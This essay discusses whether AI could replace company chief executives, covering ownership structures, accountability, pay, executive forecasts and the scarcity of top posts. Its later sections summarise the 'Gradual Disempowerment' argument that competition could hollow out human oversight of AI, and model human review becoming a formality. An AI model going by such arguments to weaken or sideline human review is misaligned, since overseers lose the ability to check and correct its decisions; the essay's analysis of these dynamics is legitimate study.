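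Anthropic's structure keeps people in control of the company but doesn't require a human chief executive. It might make an AI chief executive more likely. If the founders and the trust's directors wanted to give the job to Claude, outside shareholders could not stop them.

This kind of control is becoming more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. But the person in control isn't always the chief executive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is controlled by two founders who no longer run it.

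Most companies have no controlling founder, so their boards could more freely replace a chief executive with AI. The directors would keep their own seats, which Delaware law reserves for people. Many directors are current or former executives and might hesitate to set the example, but competitors could go ahead without them. The start-up Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and give an AI system real authority to double its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). If that works, investors could buy other companies and do the same, though they might have to pay the chief executives generously to step aside.

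### Someone to blame and dismiss

Even if owners could appoint an AI leader, staff, customers and investors might refuse to accept it. David Wilkins, a Harvard law professor interviewed by Colvin, argues that a leader has to make the right decision and also make people feel they have been heard and judged fairly by someone they can understand. Sandle (2026) writes in *Who should lead in the age of AI?* that Canadians are wary of giving top posts to AI, and thinks the damage to a company's reputation could outweigh any operational gain.

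A company can switch off an AI system faster than it can remove a chief executive, and it owes the system no severance pay. But switching off a system punishes nobody, and after a disastrous merger, people who have lost their jobs or savings may want somebody responsible to lose something too. They could still blame the directors who chose the system. The wish for someone to blame is therefore a good reason to keep at least one person formally in charge, but a weaker reason to have that person do a chief executive's work.

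Workers have so far been fairly willing to deal with AI in authority. Given the choice, most applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines picked an AI interviewer, and the staff of the AI-run shop in San Francisco were content. But none of these people had to accept a pay cut or a factory closure on an AI's orders. People tolerate an unusual boss more easily when little is at stake, especially if the arrangement is an experiment.

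Politicians are much better protected from being replaced by machines than chief executives are, because voters can insist on a person. Voters choose who holds office and, indirectly, who may stand. Most employees can't vote out their chief executive, and most customers don't know who runs the companies they buy from.

### What people pay for a person

The economist Anton Korinek, also interviewed by Colvin, expects people to keep some jobs "merely for the fact of being human", even when AI could do them better and more cheaply. He calls these "nostalgic jobs". In an OECD study, experts surveyed before ChatGPT's release rated religious workers the hardest to automate of 48 kinds of worker, followed by top executives.

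People have different reasons for wanting a human in each of these jobs. A congregation may want a priest who shares its faith, and a lonely patient may want a carer's company. A defendant may want a judge who knows what prison would mean. A company's customers rarely want anything similar from its chief executive, whom they have usually never met.

A preference for people also has to be strong enough to outweigh a difference in price. Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, points out that most couples would rather have a live musician at their wedding ceremony, but most use a recording because it is much cheaper and more convenient. In the experiment with labelled pictures, people valued a picture less when they thought AI had made it, but the experiment did not offer them the AI version at a hundredth of the price.

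Even work that needs a person can be badly paid. Parents want a human to look after a small child, and no machine can do it yet. But the median American childcare worker earned $14.60 an hour in 2023, compared with $23.11 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many people can do the work, and many parents can't afford to pay more. A job can therefore survive because buyers want a person to do it, but high pay also depends on how few people can do it and how much the buyers have to spend.

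Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar of King's Business School in London doubt that the human touch will preserve many paid jobs. In Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, they suggest that AI could do the diagnosis or therapy while friends and relatives provide the human presence for free. This is plausible for a short appointment, but much less so for someone with dementia who needs company all day and whose relatives may have jobs or live far away.

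### Saying what an organisation is for

An AI leader needs an aim, however capable it is. Whether a newspaper should keep a foreign bureau that loses money depends on what its owners want from it, and no amount of forecasting skill can determine that.

Tuncdogan and Acar base a prediction about all work on this. They expect the last human job to be "human feedback provider", meaning someone who tells AI what people want. They argue that once a computer understands people completely, it can do anything people can do, so no job can outlast feedback provider. The conclusion doesn't follow for physical work, because a robot could know exactly what a customer wants and still be unable to fix a pipe.

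The argument also gives little reason to keep people as chief executives. Nearly anyone can say what they want, and customers already do so by choosing what to buy. A chief executive's opinion of what customers want is second-hand, and AI could ask the customers directly.

The case for people keeping leadership posts is stronger when people want different things. The owners of a chemical plant may want profits while its workers want secure jobs and the nearby town wants a clean river. AI could work out what each group would accept and suggest a compromise, but only the owners, the directors and, through the law, the voters have the right to impose one, and they may keep that right for a very long time.

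Exercising the right could take little work, though. A charity's trustees can set its aims in a few meetings a year and leave the rest to its staff. If AI did the work of the staff and the chief executive, the trustees would still set the aims, but nobody would need to lead the charity full-time.

### Keeping the title while AI decides

Companies are more likely to keep a human chief executive who approves what AI proposes than to give the post to AI or leave the job unchanged. Michael Ioffe heads Arist, whose AI agents interview thousands of a client's employees within 72 hours and recommend solutions to the client's problems. He expects agents to recommend most large corporate changes within a few years, including new products and layoffs, but says an executive will always make "the final call" (Tech Times UK's *AI Is Coming for More Than Your Job* (2026)). Ioffe has a commercial reason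 to say this, because executives buy Arist's product.

The final choice may be a small part of a decision. Arist's agents can choose which employees to interview and how much weight to give each answer. An executive who then picks from three options controls the choice, but not which problems and options came up.

The executive's changes may also stop helping as AI improves. Suppose an executive reviews every decision an AI system makes, corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the right ones. If the AI is right a fraction *a* of the time, the share of right decisions after the review is

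0.95 × *a* + 0.5 × (1 − *a*)

| Right decisions by AI alone | Right decisions after review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 98% | 94.1% |

Once AI is right more than about 91% of the time, this executive does more harm than good. A board that knew this would want the executive to approve everything, and the final call would become a formality. The board couldn't know this about the biggest decisions, because their results take years and depend on luck. People will therefore probably keep real influence longest over rare, large decisions such as mergers, unless AI's success with small decisions persuades boards to trust it with large ones.

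*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like this could happen across the whole economy without any AI system seizing power. Companies that let AI make more decisions would act faster and make better choices. Competitors that kept strict human oversight would be at a growing disadvantage and would lose investment. Before long, AI would be doing so much work, so quickly, that people could no longer check it properly. Leaders who resisted would lose out to those who didn't. People might stay in office and even become richer, but with less and less influence over what happens.

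The argument extends to governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have had to take account of their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI met those needs, people could still vote for human politicians, but the politicians would have less reason to do what voters want.

Competition could weaken human control of companies without removing the human at the top. Huxiu's *21世纪CEO会否被AI取代？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on whether AI will replace chief executives, puts their pay at listed American companies at about 300 times an ordinary worker's. In a company with 100,000 workers, that is about 0.3% of the wage bill. A large company can afford a human figurehead, and law and public opinion give it reasons to have one. Letting that person slow down or spoil thousands of decisions would cost much more. The commentary predicts a similar result, in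 which AI first assists the chief executive, then performs some of the duties, and finally makes the main decisions while the person keeps a ceremonial role.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that forecasts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled while people still improved AI's decisions, competition would favour companies that kept people involved. Governments could also require human review of certain decisions, which would slow all domestic competitors equally, though not foreign ones. The pressure to replace people in the top posts is still hypothetical, since most of the businesses that AI has run with real money have lost money.

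### What executives and investors predict

Many of the best-known predictions about top jobs come from people who hold them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen suggested in 2025 that investing in start-ups might be one of the last jobs people still do. Andreessen argued that even the best investors miss most of the great companies of their time, so success must depend on taste, psychology and relationships with founders rather than on anything like a science.

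A record of frequent misses could equally mean that luck matters more than skill. Venture capitalists also wait years to find out whether a start-up has succeeded. That delay would make their work, like a chief executive's, hard for AI to learn. This somewhat supports Andreessen's forecast, but it doesn't show that people are good at the job.

Chief executives disagree about AI taking their own posts. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. Eight months later he said that people want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions and "don't really want an AI CEO" (The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*). The table adds views reported by Huxiu and ITPro.

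| Speaker | View | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Venture capital may be among the last human jobs | Investors pay Andreessen's firm to choose start-ups |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI should be first with an AI chief executive | Sells AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2026 | People don't want an AI chief executive | Sells AI, and gains if people fear it less |
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | A chief executive's work may be among the easiest for AI | Sells AI |
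| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | The idea of AI running a whole company is far-fetched | Sells AI as a tool for people at work |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI will not replace Huang or other senior executives | Sells AI chips to other executives' companies |
| Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna | AI can do every job, including Siemiatkowski's | Promotes Klarna's use of AI to automate jobs |

People who sell AI appear on both sides, so knowing that a speaker sells AI doesn't help predict their view. Saying that AI could do a chief executive's job advertises the product and carries little risk for the speaker while nobody is offering to make the change, but saying that people will stay in charge reassures customers, regulators and staff. Altman and Amodei also softened their warnings about other people's jobs in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Altman admitted he had been "pretty wrong" about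 AI's economic impact, and that Amodei now thought automation might expand the work people do. Anthropic filed to sell shares five months later. Both men may have changed their minds because large job losses had not arrived, but both also had companies to promote.

A survey by edX, which sells online courses, found that 49% of chief executives thought AI could automate or replace most or all of their job, compared with 20% of IT workers, according to ITPro. The difference may partly reflect how well each group knew the technology. The question also combined "most" with "all", so the 49% doesn't show how many chief executives expected AI to replace them rather than take over most of their tasks.

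### How few top posts there are

If people do keep the top posts, very few will benefit directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 211,000 chief executives in the United States in May 2023, or one in 720 of the country's roughly 152 million employees. The count includes the heads of many small organisations. Even if each chief executive kept five human colleagues, fewer than 1% of today's employees would still have jobs.

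Some companies are already combining senior posts. Fortune (2026) reports that one executive at the drug maker Moderna now runs both human resources and technology. If AI prepares most of the decisions, one person can be responsible for more departments.

AI could also create top posts by making companies easier to start. Someone who could never afford staff might run a business with AI agents and, in a sense, become a chief executive. But the United States would need about 700 times as many chief executive posts as it has now to give one to every employee, and each new business would have to find customers. Many of these chief executives would manage no people, so they would be more like today's self-employed workers. Their income would depend on selling something that customers can't get more cheaply from AI.

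Most people's income would therefore depend more on who owns companies and how governments tax and share the profits than on whether humans run them. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for work has made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century. A rule that every company must have a human chief executive would protect only a tiny part of that pay.
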